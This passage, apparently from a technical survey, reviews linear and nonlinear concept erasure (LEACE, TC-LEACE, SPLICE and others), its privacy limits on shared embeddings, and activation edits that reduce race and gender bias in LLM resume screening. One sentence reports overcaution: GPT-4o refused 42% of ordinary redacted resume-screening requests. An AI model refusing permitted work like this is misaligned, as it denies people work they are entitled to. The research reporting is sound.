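The LEACE figures may also be too high. Three of the scrubbed Pythia models did worse than the last row, which uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only its grammar should still be able to use those frequencies. The excess is probably damage from feeding later layers activations unlike those in training. The random control can't measure this damage well, because a few random directions among thousands usually carry little of an activation's variation, while the directions for parts of speech may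 carry a lot. Random edits that changed the activations by the same total amount would be a stricter control.

LEACE can lengthen some activations, and in early scrubbing runs they grew through the layers until the computation broke down. Where the formula would have increased the overall variance, the researchers mixed it with SAL's projection. Both matrices send the concept's directions to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the guarantee still holds. However, the mixture changes the activations more than LEACE alone would.

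### What the proof adds

R-LACE had already brought a gender classifier to chance, so LEACE's advantage is its proof rather than lower probe accuracy. The theorem shows that no linear predictor can do better. With a method that works by trial, researchers know only that the classifiers they tried have failed, and the adversarial model shows how misleading that can be.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser and not automatically to new data, whose averages will differ slightly. The guarantee also covers only linear predictors applied to the whole dataset. After LEACE, nonlinear predictors can still recover gender from word vectors 96.3% of the time, according to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), and gender can remain readable within a single profession.

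The guarantee also applies to methods other than LEACE. It covers Mean Projection, which makes the class averages equal, and SAL when it removes every direction that covaries with the concept. Both methods had this property before anyone proved it. LEACE's advantage over them is that it makes the smallest change to the representations.

That advantage often disappears when a classifier is refitted after erasure. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections erase the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either. In the two-dimensional example, a classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ computes (0.6 w₁ + w₂)x₂ from LEACE's output and w₂x₂ from the ordinary projection's. Refitting can give x₂ any weight in both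 cases, so keeping the first coordinate close to its old value doesn't improve the predictions.

The size of the change matters when the later part of the model stays fixed, as it does in most uses of a language model. Holstege and colleagues tested this at the last layer of Llama models with unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype score rises by one unit, and did the same for a factual score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". A factor of 1 means no effect.

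| Eraser | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

LEACE removed the stereotype about as well as SAL and kept more of the factual information, but on Llama 3 it still lost more than half of the factual factor. Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, which also requires the covariance with the wanted information to stay the same. It needs labels for that information, and on Llama 2 it strengthened the factual effect well beyond its original level. The size of a change to the activations doesn't depend on which information is wanted, so a minimal change doesn't guarantee that a particular task survives, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) also notes.

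The need for labels limits LEACE in another way. In the dataset used to test SHIFT, all the professors are male and all the nurses are female, so gender and profession have the same labels and the same covariance with the activations. Fitting LEACE to gender on that set would erase profession too. LEACE could help only if it were fitted to labelled texts that include female professors or male nurses, and a developer who has those texts could also retrain the classifier on them. Retraining the last layer also beat LEACE in Ravuru and Srivastava's test on CivilComments.

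LEACE has therefore beaten other erasers on speed, certainty and how little it changes the vectors. The published experiments don't show that it beats word deletion or retraining on tasks such as fair classification. The case for LEACE is strongest when someone must share vectors without controlling which linear classifiers others will train on them, because its theorem covers every linear classifier, at least on the data used to fit it, while tests cover only the classifiers tried.

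### Steering by removal as a special case

The formula for ablating a direction, h′ = h − (h · s)s, came into use without a theory of when it is the best edit. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is a special case of LEACE. The two are the same when s is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, scaled to length 1, and the activations have average zero and variance 1 in every direction. Whitening then changes nothing, so W is the identity matrix. The covariance σ equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so it points along s, and LEACE reduces to the formula above.

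Real activations don't meet these conditions. Ablating along the difference of averages still guards the concept, but it may not be the smallest edit that does so, as in the two-dimensional example.

The same algebra covers edits that swap a concept for its opposite. Subtracting twice as much reverses the sign of the covariance instead of setting it to zero. Gaintseva and colleagues call the minimal version of this edit LEACE-Switch. It swaps the concepts in both directions, which is often unwanted. When they used it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, prompts for motorcycles began to produce horses. Their method, MidSteer, matches the covariance of one concept to that of another and avoids this. On motorcycle prompts, a score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3 with LEACE-Switch but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

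Another experiment tested replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest strength reported in the main results, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346, and plain steering raised it slightly. The experiment compared only activation methods and didn't include a prompt asking for a polite answer, so it doesn't show that MidSteer beats the strongest baseline for steering. MidSteer does have a practical advantage over longer prompts, because a developer can fold an affine edit into the model's weights without adding computation each time the model runs.

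### Whether erasure counts as interpretability

There is a good case that LEACE doesn't count as an interpretability method. Its theorem is a linear algebra result about any labelled vectors, whether or not they come from a neural network. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces. Removing one direction brought linear detection of glasses, smiles or beards to within a percentage point of guessing. If the labels are available whenever the eraser runs, an even smaller edit is possible, which amounts to taking the residual from an ordinary regression of the activations on the labels. For a two-valued concept, this means subtracting each group's average and adding back the overall average. Statisticians adjust columns of survey data in the same way. LEACE also fails Marks's requirement that an interpretability technique rely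 on a person's understanding of the model's computation, because the user supplies the concept and learns nothing about how the model works.

One argument in favour is that the method does a practical task by reading and editing internal activations, so a developer with access only to inputs and outputs couldn't use it. Its value also depends on how neural networks store features. *LEACE* cites interpretability research showing that networks often store them in linear subspaces, and gives this as the reason to expect that a linear eraser could be enough for a deep network. If networks stored grammar only in nonlinear patterns, the theorem would still hold, but scrubbing the linear part would hardly have affected their predictions.

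Both answers are partly right, because the proof doesn't depend on any discovery about neural networks, but its usefulness inside them does. LEACE is best counted as a win for combining access to activations with labelled examples. It gives some support to the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, but it isn't evidence that anyone has understood a particular model.

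## What the erasure guarantee does not cover

A hospital might use LEACE to erase a concept from embeddings of its X-rays before sharing them, so that researchers elsewhere can train a disease classifier without seeing the images. The theorem in *LEACE* doesn't protect the erased concept if those researchers train nonlinear classifiers, apply a classifier to patients who weren't in the sample used to fit the eraser, or combine an embedding with what they already know about a patient.

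### Nonlinear classifiers

LEACE makes the average activations of two groups equal, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose the activations along one direction are −2 and 2 for women and −0.5 and 0.5 for men. Both averages are zero, so the erasure guarantee holds, but the rule "more than 1 away from zero means a woman" still classifies every case correctly.

*LEACE* defines guardedness relative to a family of predictors, so guarding a concept stops a model from using it only if that family is expressive enough compared with the model. Linear predictors are much less expressive than the layers after an edit in the middle of a deep network, so those layers may still use the concept.

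*Erasing the Wrong Thing* used LEACE to erase attributes such as glasses and blond hair from four image models' embeddings of CelebA faces, then tested whether classifiers could still predict those attributes for people whose photographs were not used to fit the eraser. Linear classifiers reached average AUROCs of 0.538–0.554, barely above chance, but small neural networks with two hidden layers reached 0.863–0.903. On these embeddings, LEACE gave almost no protection against an attacker who trains such a network.

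### New data

Because of sampling error, a small difference between the group averages remains in new data. It is tiny in any one dimension, but embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. With d dimensions and n fitting examples, of which a share p has the attribute, a linear attacker who somehow knew the leftover direction would reach an AUROC of roughly

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p))))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With 768 dimensions and p at one half, this gives 0.65 for 10,000 examples and 0.55 for 100,000. Real attackers do worse, because they have to estimate the leftover direction from their own data.

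A hospital can avoid this problem by fitting the eraser on the exact embeddings it will release. The guarantee then holds for those embeddings, but not for embeddings of patients the hospital adds later.

### What the task label already reveals

An attacker may also know the label that the embeddings are meant to predict. Suppose 80% of people with a sensitive attribute have the positive task label, against 20% of people without it. The label alone is then a fairly good guide to the attribute. Draw one person from each group at random. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, only the person with the attribute has the positive label, so the label ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 it ranks them the wrong way round, and in the remaining 0.32 of cases the two labels tie. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. In general, it is

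½ + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the two shares, here 0.6.

A hospital might therefore attack its own embeddings and compare the result with 0.80. An attack that scores 0.75 looks harmless, because anyone with the labels could do better. But that score is an average over two kinds of pairs. If the attack has an AUROC of 0.90 on the 32% of pairs with the same label and 0.68 on the other 68%, the total is

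0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.75

Someone who knows the patients' diagnoses could use the embeddings to tell which patients with the same diagnosis have the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage. A score above 0.80 would prove conditional leakage, but a lower score wouldn't rule it out.

### Why the two kinds of erasure conflict

The main theorem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is that if the task label and the attribute are associated, no embedding can guard the attribute both over the whole population and within each task label while keeping a linear task signal.

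The proof is short. Take any linear score that averages g₁ for positive labels and g₀ for negative ones. If the embedding guards the attribute within each label, these averages are the same for people with and without the attribute. A group in which a share π has the positive label then has the average g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀), so the two groups differ by

β(g₁ − g₀)

Guarding the attribute over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score no longer provides any information about the task on average.

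The next table continues the 80% and 20% example. It shows average task scores under each kind of erasure, assuming that positives score 1 point more than negatives within each group.

| Group | Guarded within each label | Guarded over the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute, positive label | 1 | 0.4 |
| Attribute, negative label | 0 | −0.6 |
| No attribute, positive label | 1 | 1 |
| No attribute, negative label | 0 | 0 |
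| Average with the attribute | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average without it | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the last column, the overall averages match, but only because people with the attribute score 0.6 lower than others with the same label. A linear classifier that knows the label can use that gap to predict the attribute.

The shift also hurts task performance. The score gap between a positive with the attribute and a negative without it has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width and the classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 within each group, its AUROC on these pairs falls to about 0.70. It rises to 0.98 on pairs of a positive without the attribute and a negative with it, but those are much rarer.

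Making the eraser nonlinear doesn't remove the conflict. If the embedding becomes fully independent of an attribute associated with the task label, any score that still carries information about the label must depend on the attribute among examples with the same label, for at least one label. Fair-classification researchers already knew this more general result.

An embedding can leak the attribute among examples with the same task label, even when the label and the attribute are unrelated. Suppose the two are independent fair coin tosses and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but together with the task label it reveals the attribute exactly.

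### Erasing within each label

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) applies LEACE to two variables instead of one. For positives, the first variable is the attribute minus its average among positives, and for negatives it is zero. The second is defined the same way, with positives and negatives swapped. If the two groups in the running example are equally large, 80% of positives have the attribute, so the first variable is 0.2 for positives who have it and −0.8 for positives who don't.

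TC-LEACE removes up to two directions, compared with one for LEACE. Fitting it requires examples with both the task label and the concept label, but the hospital can then apply a single map to every embedding without knowing either label. By design, TC-LEACE leaves the association with the concept that the task label itself reveals, so the erasure guarantee does not hold over the whole population.

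### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The researchers tested both methods on detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUROC of 0.886.

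The eraser and the attackers were fitted on separate groups of patients. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Except in the linear row, the attacks use linear classifiers or small neural networks, whichever did better on validation data.

| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
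| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE embeddings would pass two common checks. A linear probe on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees, and the attack without the diagnosis scores 0.804, below 0.886. But an attacker who knows the diagnosis scores 0.771 among images that share it. TC-LEACE would look leakier than LEACE from the first row alone, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis.

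TC-LEACE mainly helps preserve task performance. LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042, about three quarters less. Most of LEACE's loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one, as the theorem predicts, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The choice of method matters much less to a recipient who trains a small neural network, which loses only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE.

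Part of the leakage in the table comes from fitting the eraser on other patients. In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers fitted each eraser on the embeddings to be released. Linear attackers then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Small networks scored 0.740 and 0.655. TC-LEACE therefore protects better when the hospital can fit it on the embeddings being released, though a network can still recover a good deal of the information it was meant to erase.

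Another method, the regression edit that needs the attribute's label for every vector, made tubes easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis. It subtracts the same vector from the embedding of every image with a tube. That vector includes much of the difference between sick and healthy lungs, so subtracting it pushes images with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis. A small network's AUROC for detecting tubes within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 on unedited embeddings to 0.944 on edited ones.

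These results come from one pair of labels at one hospital. Only 170 of the images show a tube without pneumothorax, so the estimates for patients without pneumothorax are uncertain.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The researchers used CelebA to test whether the pattern is more general. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute as the task and the other as the concept to erase, and kept the 85 pairs that had enough images in every combination. The association β was usually weak, with absolute values ranging from 0 to 0.68.

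| Result, range over four image models | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack AUROC among faces with the same task label | 0.860–0.900 | lower by 0.004–0.009 |
| Linear task loss from pairs across attribute groups, all 85 | 0.011–0.014 | 0.0044–0.0069 |
| The same, most strongly associated third | 0.031–0.039 | about two thirds lower |

LEACE left 91.5–97.3% of the original leakage within labels, measured by how far AUROC exceeded 0.5. TC-LEACE hardly changed this, because most of the remaining information was nonlinear.

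TC-LEACE's benefit to the task depends on how strongly the pair is associated. In the most weakly associated third of pairs, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, presumably because it can remove a second direction for no gain. Across all 85 pairs, the planned test of its benefit was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The chest X-rays are therefore a favourable case for TC-LEACE, and a developer should check β before choosing it.

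The researchers could also predict the loss before erasing anything by putting the classifier's AUROC within each attribute group into the normal-distribution calculation above. The predictions were off by only about 0.003 on average.

### Erasers that match whole distributions

Equal averages are too weak a goal if nonlinear attackers are the main concern. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* trains a projection to make the groups' entire distributions indistinguishable. Other methods penalise HSIC, a measure of dependence that adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and of the concept. LEACE removes only the covariance between the activation and the concept themselves. In the example with women at −2 and 2 and men at −0.5 and 0.5, x has no covariance with gender, but x² does, since it is 4 for women and 0.25 for men. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only if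 the activation and the concept are independent.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train an encoder to lower the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between its output and the concept while keeping it high between the output and the original activation. They then transform the output so that useful information is easier to preserve, and repeat both steps. On BERT embeddings, their method reduced the accuracy of several kinds of nonlinear classifier to close to chance. It also lowered task accuracy, and did so more when the researchers made race and sentiment more strongly associated in the data.

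Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation x into an erased vector z, and the decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept's value c. Because the decoder receives c separately, z doesn't have to carry it. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

averaged over the data, where d is the decoder and λ sets the strength of erasure. The next table shows their results on *Bias in Bios* in percent. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without profession labels, at a similar level of gender accuracy.

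| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession, encoder–decoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

Always guessing the more common gender gets about 54% right, so erasure on Llama is clearly incomplete. Neither study includes LEACE as a baseline. In the LEACE paper's experiment on BERT, LEACE left profession accuracy at about 78% after refitting, so protection against nonlinear classifiers seems to lower accuracy by at least a few points more than LEACE does, although the classifiers differ.

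Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of the concept, then z keeps all the other information in x and no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from z. They note that training may not reach that ideal. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which is false for gender and profession. The only evidence that the concept has been erased therefore comes from the classifiers people have tried. These methods are a better choice than LEACE against nonlinear attackers, but they offer weaker assurance against linear ones, because LEACE's proof applies to the fitted eraser.

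### Keeping the task's covariance

SPLICE (called SPLINCE in later papers) is a variant of LEACE that also preserves the covariance with a chosen task label. The earlier proof from Holstege and colleagues shows that it has no advantage over LEACE once a linear classifier is refitted without a penalty on large weights. In the chest X-ray study, the AUROC of refitted linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLICE and LEACE.

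SPLICE's advantage over LEACE appears when the penalty is present or the classifier is frozen. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors on samples in which being a professor was correlated with being male to varying degrees, then tested it on data without that correlation. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE pulled ahead of LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy. In two of three frozen Llama models, SPLICE also did better than LEACE at identifying which profession a pronoun refers to.

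SPLICE is therefore the better choice for editing the last layer of a fixed model when the developer knows which information to keep. It sometimes fails at middle layers, where preserving the covariance can distort the activations. Like LEACE, it does not help on the biographies from the SHIFT experiment, where gender and profession have the same covariance with the activations. When the attribute and the task label are associated, the theorem on conditional leakage also implies that SPLICE, because it keeps the task signal, must leave the attribute linearly readable among the examples with at least one of the labels.

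### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model, so in principle it can also remove nonlinear information. The developer can give the adversary the task label so that training targets leakage within labels. In practice, a classifier trained afterwards often recovers the concept, as it did in the earlier BERT experiment. Akbari and colleagues tested five baselines on fine-tuned BERT, including an adversarial method. On three datasets, even the best baseline left gender or race predictable 12 to 14 percentage points above chance.

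Adversarial training may still help a developer who controls the final classifier and can measure its fairness directly. It is a poor choice for sharing vectors, because one adversary's failure to recover the removed information is little evidence that another will fail.

### Withholding the vectors or retraining the classifier

Not sharing the embeddings is the surest protection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* suggests access restrictions and data use agreements when nonlinear attackers are a threat, but does not test them against erasure. The hospital could also share only the diagnoses, which predict tubes with an AUROC of 0.886 and reveal nothing more about them. However, if the hospital withholds the embeddings, others cannot train new classifiers on them.

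Sharing a classifier's scores instead of its embeddings is less safe than it seems, because the scores can also reveal attributes other than the diagnosis. Linear pneumothorax scores from unedited embeddings predicted tubes with an AUROC of 0.909, higher than the diagnosis alone would allow, probably because the classifier used the tube as a cue.

Retraining is again the stronger baseline for a developer who wants a fair classifier and doesn't need to share vectors. The developer could use the examples that TC-LEACE needs to retrain the classifier on equal numbers from all four groups, which removes the association behind the conflict. The chest X-ray and CelebA experiments don't include this baseline. Measuring the retrained classifier's accuracy in each group on held-out examples would give direct evidence about fairness, but it wouldn't protect against someone who obtains the embeddings.

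## Editing race and gender directions against anti-bias prompts in hiring

Prompting beat the activation methods in most of the steering comparisons so far, so tasks on which prompts fail are a good place to look for exceptions. Screening job applications may be such a task. Earlier studies found that instructing the language model not to discriminate was enough. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions often stop working once the prompt also describes a real company. Editing the model's activations removed most of the bias that returned.

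### Identical resumes with different names

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real resumes from information technology workers and made four versions of each. The versions differed only in details, such as the name and pronouns, that suggested the candidate was a Black or White man or woman. They gave a model one version at a time and asked whether to interview the candidate. Because the qualifications were identical, any difference in interview rates must have come from those details.

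Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second said that race and gender must not influence the decision in either direction, and warned of legal consequences. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The fourth was several paragraphs on fair hiring, including a warning that a model might favour one group out of good intentions.

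With these instructions and little other context, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and text about its culture from the careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, and by up to 15 points for a single instruction. The models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. This bias persisted in three commercial models after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

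When the prompt included Meta's text, asking for a brief explanation before the answer removed most of the bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. The explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 resumes when the candidate's identity changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Newer models may need less correction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models using prompts with no company culture text or anti-bias instruction. In models released from 2024 on, the race gap ranged from zero to 3 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. But the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair in the simple setting, so the audit can't show whether newer models stay fair when the prompt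 describes a company.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

The edit is called affine concept editing. Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions in a separate synthetic dataset of short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Average the activations for each of the two groups, over all token positions. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
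2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' scores along u, which is b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model reads a resume, shift every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The last step runs at every token and every layer, for race and gender together.

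Suppose the two groups' averages are (6, 5) and (2, −1), and the standard deviations of the two entries are 1 and 2. Dividing the difference, (4, 6), by the standard deviations gives (4, 3), and scaling this to length 1 gives u = (0.8, 0.6). The averages score 7.8 and 1.0 along u, and the midpoint is 4.4. The edit moves the first average to (3.28, 2.96) and the second to (4.72, 1.04), both of which score 4.4.

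Ordinary ablation would set both scores to zero, which is far from the first group's usual score and outside the range between the two groups' usual scores. In preliminary tests, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers after ordinary ablation, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

The two edited averages in the example still differ because dividing by the standard deviations made u point in a different direction from the difference between the groups. LEACE's guarantee requires equal averages, so it doesn't cover this edit, and the case for the method depends on how the edited models behave.

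### The remaining bias and the cost

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four models with public weights. The table gives the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates. The runs with and without the edit used the same prompts, including the anti-bias instructions.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta text | Meta text, edited | GM text and top-10% rule | The same, edited | College signals race | The same, edited |
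|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias is typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The largest average is 2.4 points, for gender on Mistral with Meta's text, down from 6.8 points before the edit.

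Opposite biases cancel out in these averages. With Meta's text, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under the third instruction and men by 3.2 points under the fourth, but its average gap was only 0.7 points. The largest remaining race gap under a single instruction was 4.5 points. An employer would normally use one instruction, so the single-instruction gaps describe the risk better than the average, although each is based on only about 222 decisions per group.

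For the college test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised resumes about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The edit also reduced this gap, although its directions came from a different dataset with other signals of race. This suggests the direction represents race more generally, though the colleges may also differ in prestige. On Gemma-3 12B the edit overcorrected, and the model favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates under all four instructions.

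The next table shows the side effects in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for all candidates with Meta's text.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
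| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, its interview rates were 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates. Afterwards both were 67%, higher than either original rate. On Mistral, the rates went from 34% for White candidates and 46% for Black candidates to about 33% for both, so the edit equalised them almost entirely by lowering the rate for Black candidates.

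### Race subspaces in smaller models

An earlier experiment had found that representations of race transfer poorly from one prompt to another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small models short profiles of university and job applicants. Each profile listed a few qualifications and a name suggesting the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants, and LLaMA 3.2 3B favoured Asian and Latino ones.

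The bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across the four races for identical qualifications, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score for admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Some other instructions brought the score to zero by making Gemma reject everybody.

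Nguyen and Tan then used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace, or set of directions, by imitating a change of name. Take an applicant with activation h and another with activation s. If P keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace, the edited activation is

h′ = h − Ph + Ps

Training looks for the subspace in which this swap changes the model's decision exactly as swapping the two names would. The best subspace for admissions predicted the decision correctly 85% of the time. It had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, so it was far less specific than a single direction.

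To remove bias, the researchers took the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the subspace and replaced it with the average over a batch of applicants. This cut Gemma's bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring, while raising acceptance rates by only 5 and 2 points, respectively. On LLaMA, it cut bias by 32% for admissions but failed for hiring.

Editing a subspace learned on admissions also worked for hiring, where it lowered Gemma's score by 63%. But when the admissions profiles were reformatted as bulleted lists, the same edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. When the profiles stated the applicant's race outright, the edit worked barely better than replacing the entire activation with an average.

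Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately took their directions from a different kind of text. Their edit transferred much better, perhaps because they used larger models, removed only two directions, or edited every layer. The reason remains unclear because neither study ran both methods on the same model.

### Removing bias while keeping recognition

Some tasks require a model to recognise demographic information. For example, a translator may need to know that a name belongs to a woman to choose the right pronoun. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether ablating SAE latents can reduce stereotypes without damaging this ability.

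They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of names or professions and told it to attach a race or gender to each. For professions, they measured bias by how far the model's labels departed from an equal split:

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of labels that name group c, and R(c) is the share that group would have if all groups were named equally often. The researchers then ablated the 100 latents in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the model's answers when it labelled names.

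Ablating the race latents reduced racial bias by 34.2% and accuracy at recognising race from names by 2.1%. Ablating the gender latents reduced gender bias by only 6.1% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. Ablating education latents selected the same way increased education bias by 75.5%, because the model began to assign a bachelor's degree to professions regardless of what they require. Ablating latents selected by their correlation with education labels reduced that bias by about 31%.

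These results suggest that stereotypes and recognition are partly separable, but they are weak evidence about hiring. A model that labelled professions at random would have no bias by this measure, and the main experiments compare ways of choosing latents only with each other, not with prompts. Karvonen and Marks did compare editing with prompting on hiring decisions, but they did not test whether the edited models could still recognise race and gender where a task needs it.

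### Redaction, swapped names and counterfactual training

The second premise behind a claimed win is that the method beat every tested rival that had the same affordances. The hiring edit beat its main rival, the anti-bias prompts. With Meta's text, even the best of the four instructions for each model left race gaps of 7.2 points on Gemma-3 12B and 4.1 on Mistral. However, the affordances weren't equal, because the edit also used activations and a labelled dataset.

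Later studies also found prompts unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Japanese resumes and found that an instruction to ignore names and gender did not meaningfully reduce a bias in favour of women. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared a model's answers with those it gave when race and gender were missing from the text. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender moved its answers further from those blind answers, raising the average difference from 3.85 to 4.64 on a logarithmic scale of the odds of "yes".

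The third premise, that no untested baseline would match the method, fails for the resumes with names. Redaction, which deletes names and pronouns before the model sees the resume, makes all four versions identical, so the gap is zero apart from any randomness in the model's answers. Karvonen and Marks didn't include this baseline.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested redaction but did not compare it with an activation edit. Removing names eliminated nearly all of the gender effect, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted requests. Automatic redaction can also miss names. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a deployed resume sorter, found that the sorter's filter removed 96.6% of surnames, even after the auditors fixed a fault that let through names with a middle initial.

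Averaging over swapped names is another way to get a gap of zero. The employer runs each resume x under four identities g and uses the average probability of an interview:

s(x) = ¼ Σ p(yes | x, g)

Every version of a resume then gets the same score. This takes four times as many model runs but no access to activations. Karvonen and Marks had run every resume under all four identities, so they could have computed a version of this baseline from the model's existing answers.

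Neither method removes clues elsewhere in the resume. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that anonymised resumes still contain languages, hobbies and volunteering, which can reveal ethnicity and gender. An employer could delete these too, but some are relevant to the job. The edit is most likely to have a real advantage with such clues, so the college test matters more than the tests with names. But even in the college test, deleting the added line would have closed the gap, so a convincing test needs clues that can't be removed without losing useful information.

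Counterfactual fine-tuning could handle such clues. A developer would train the model on pairs of resumes that differ only in a demographic signal, and penalise it when the two answers differ:

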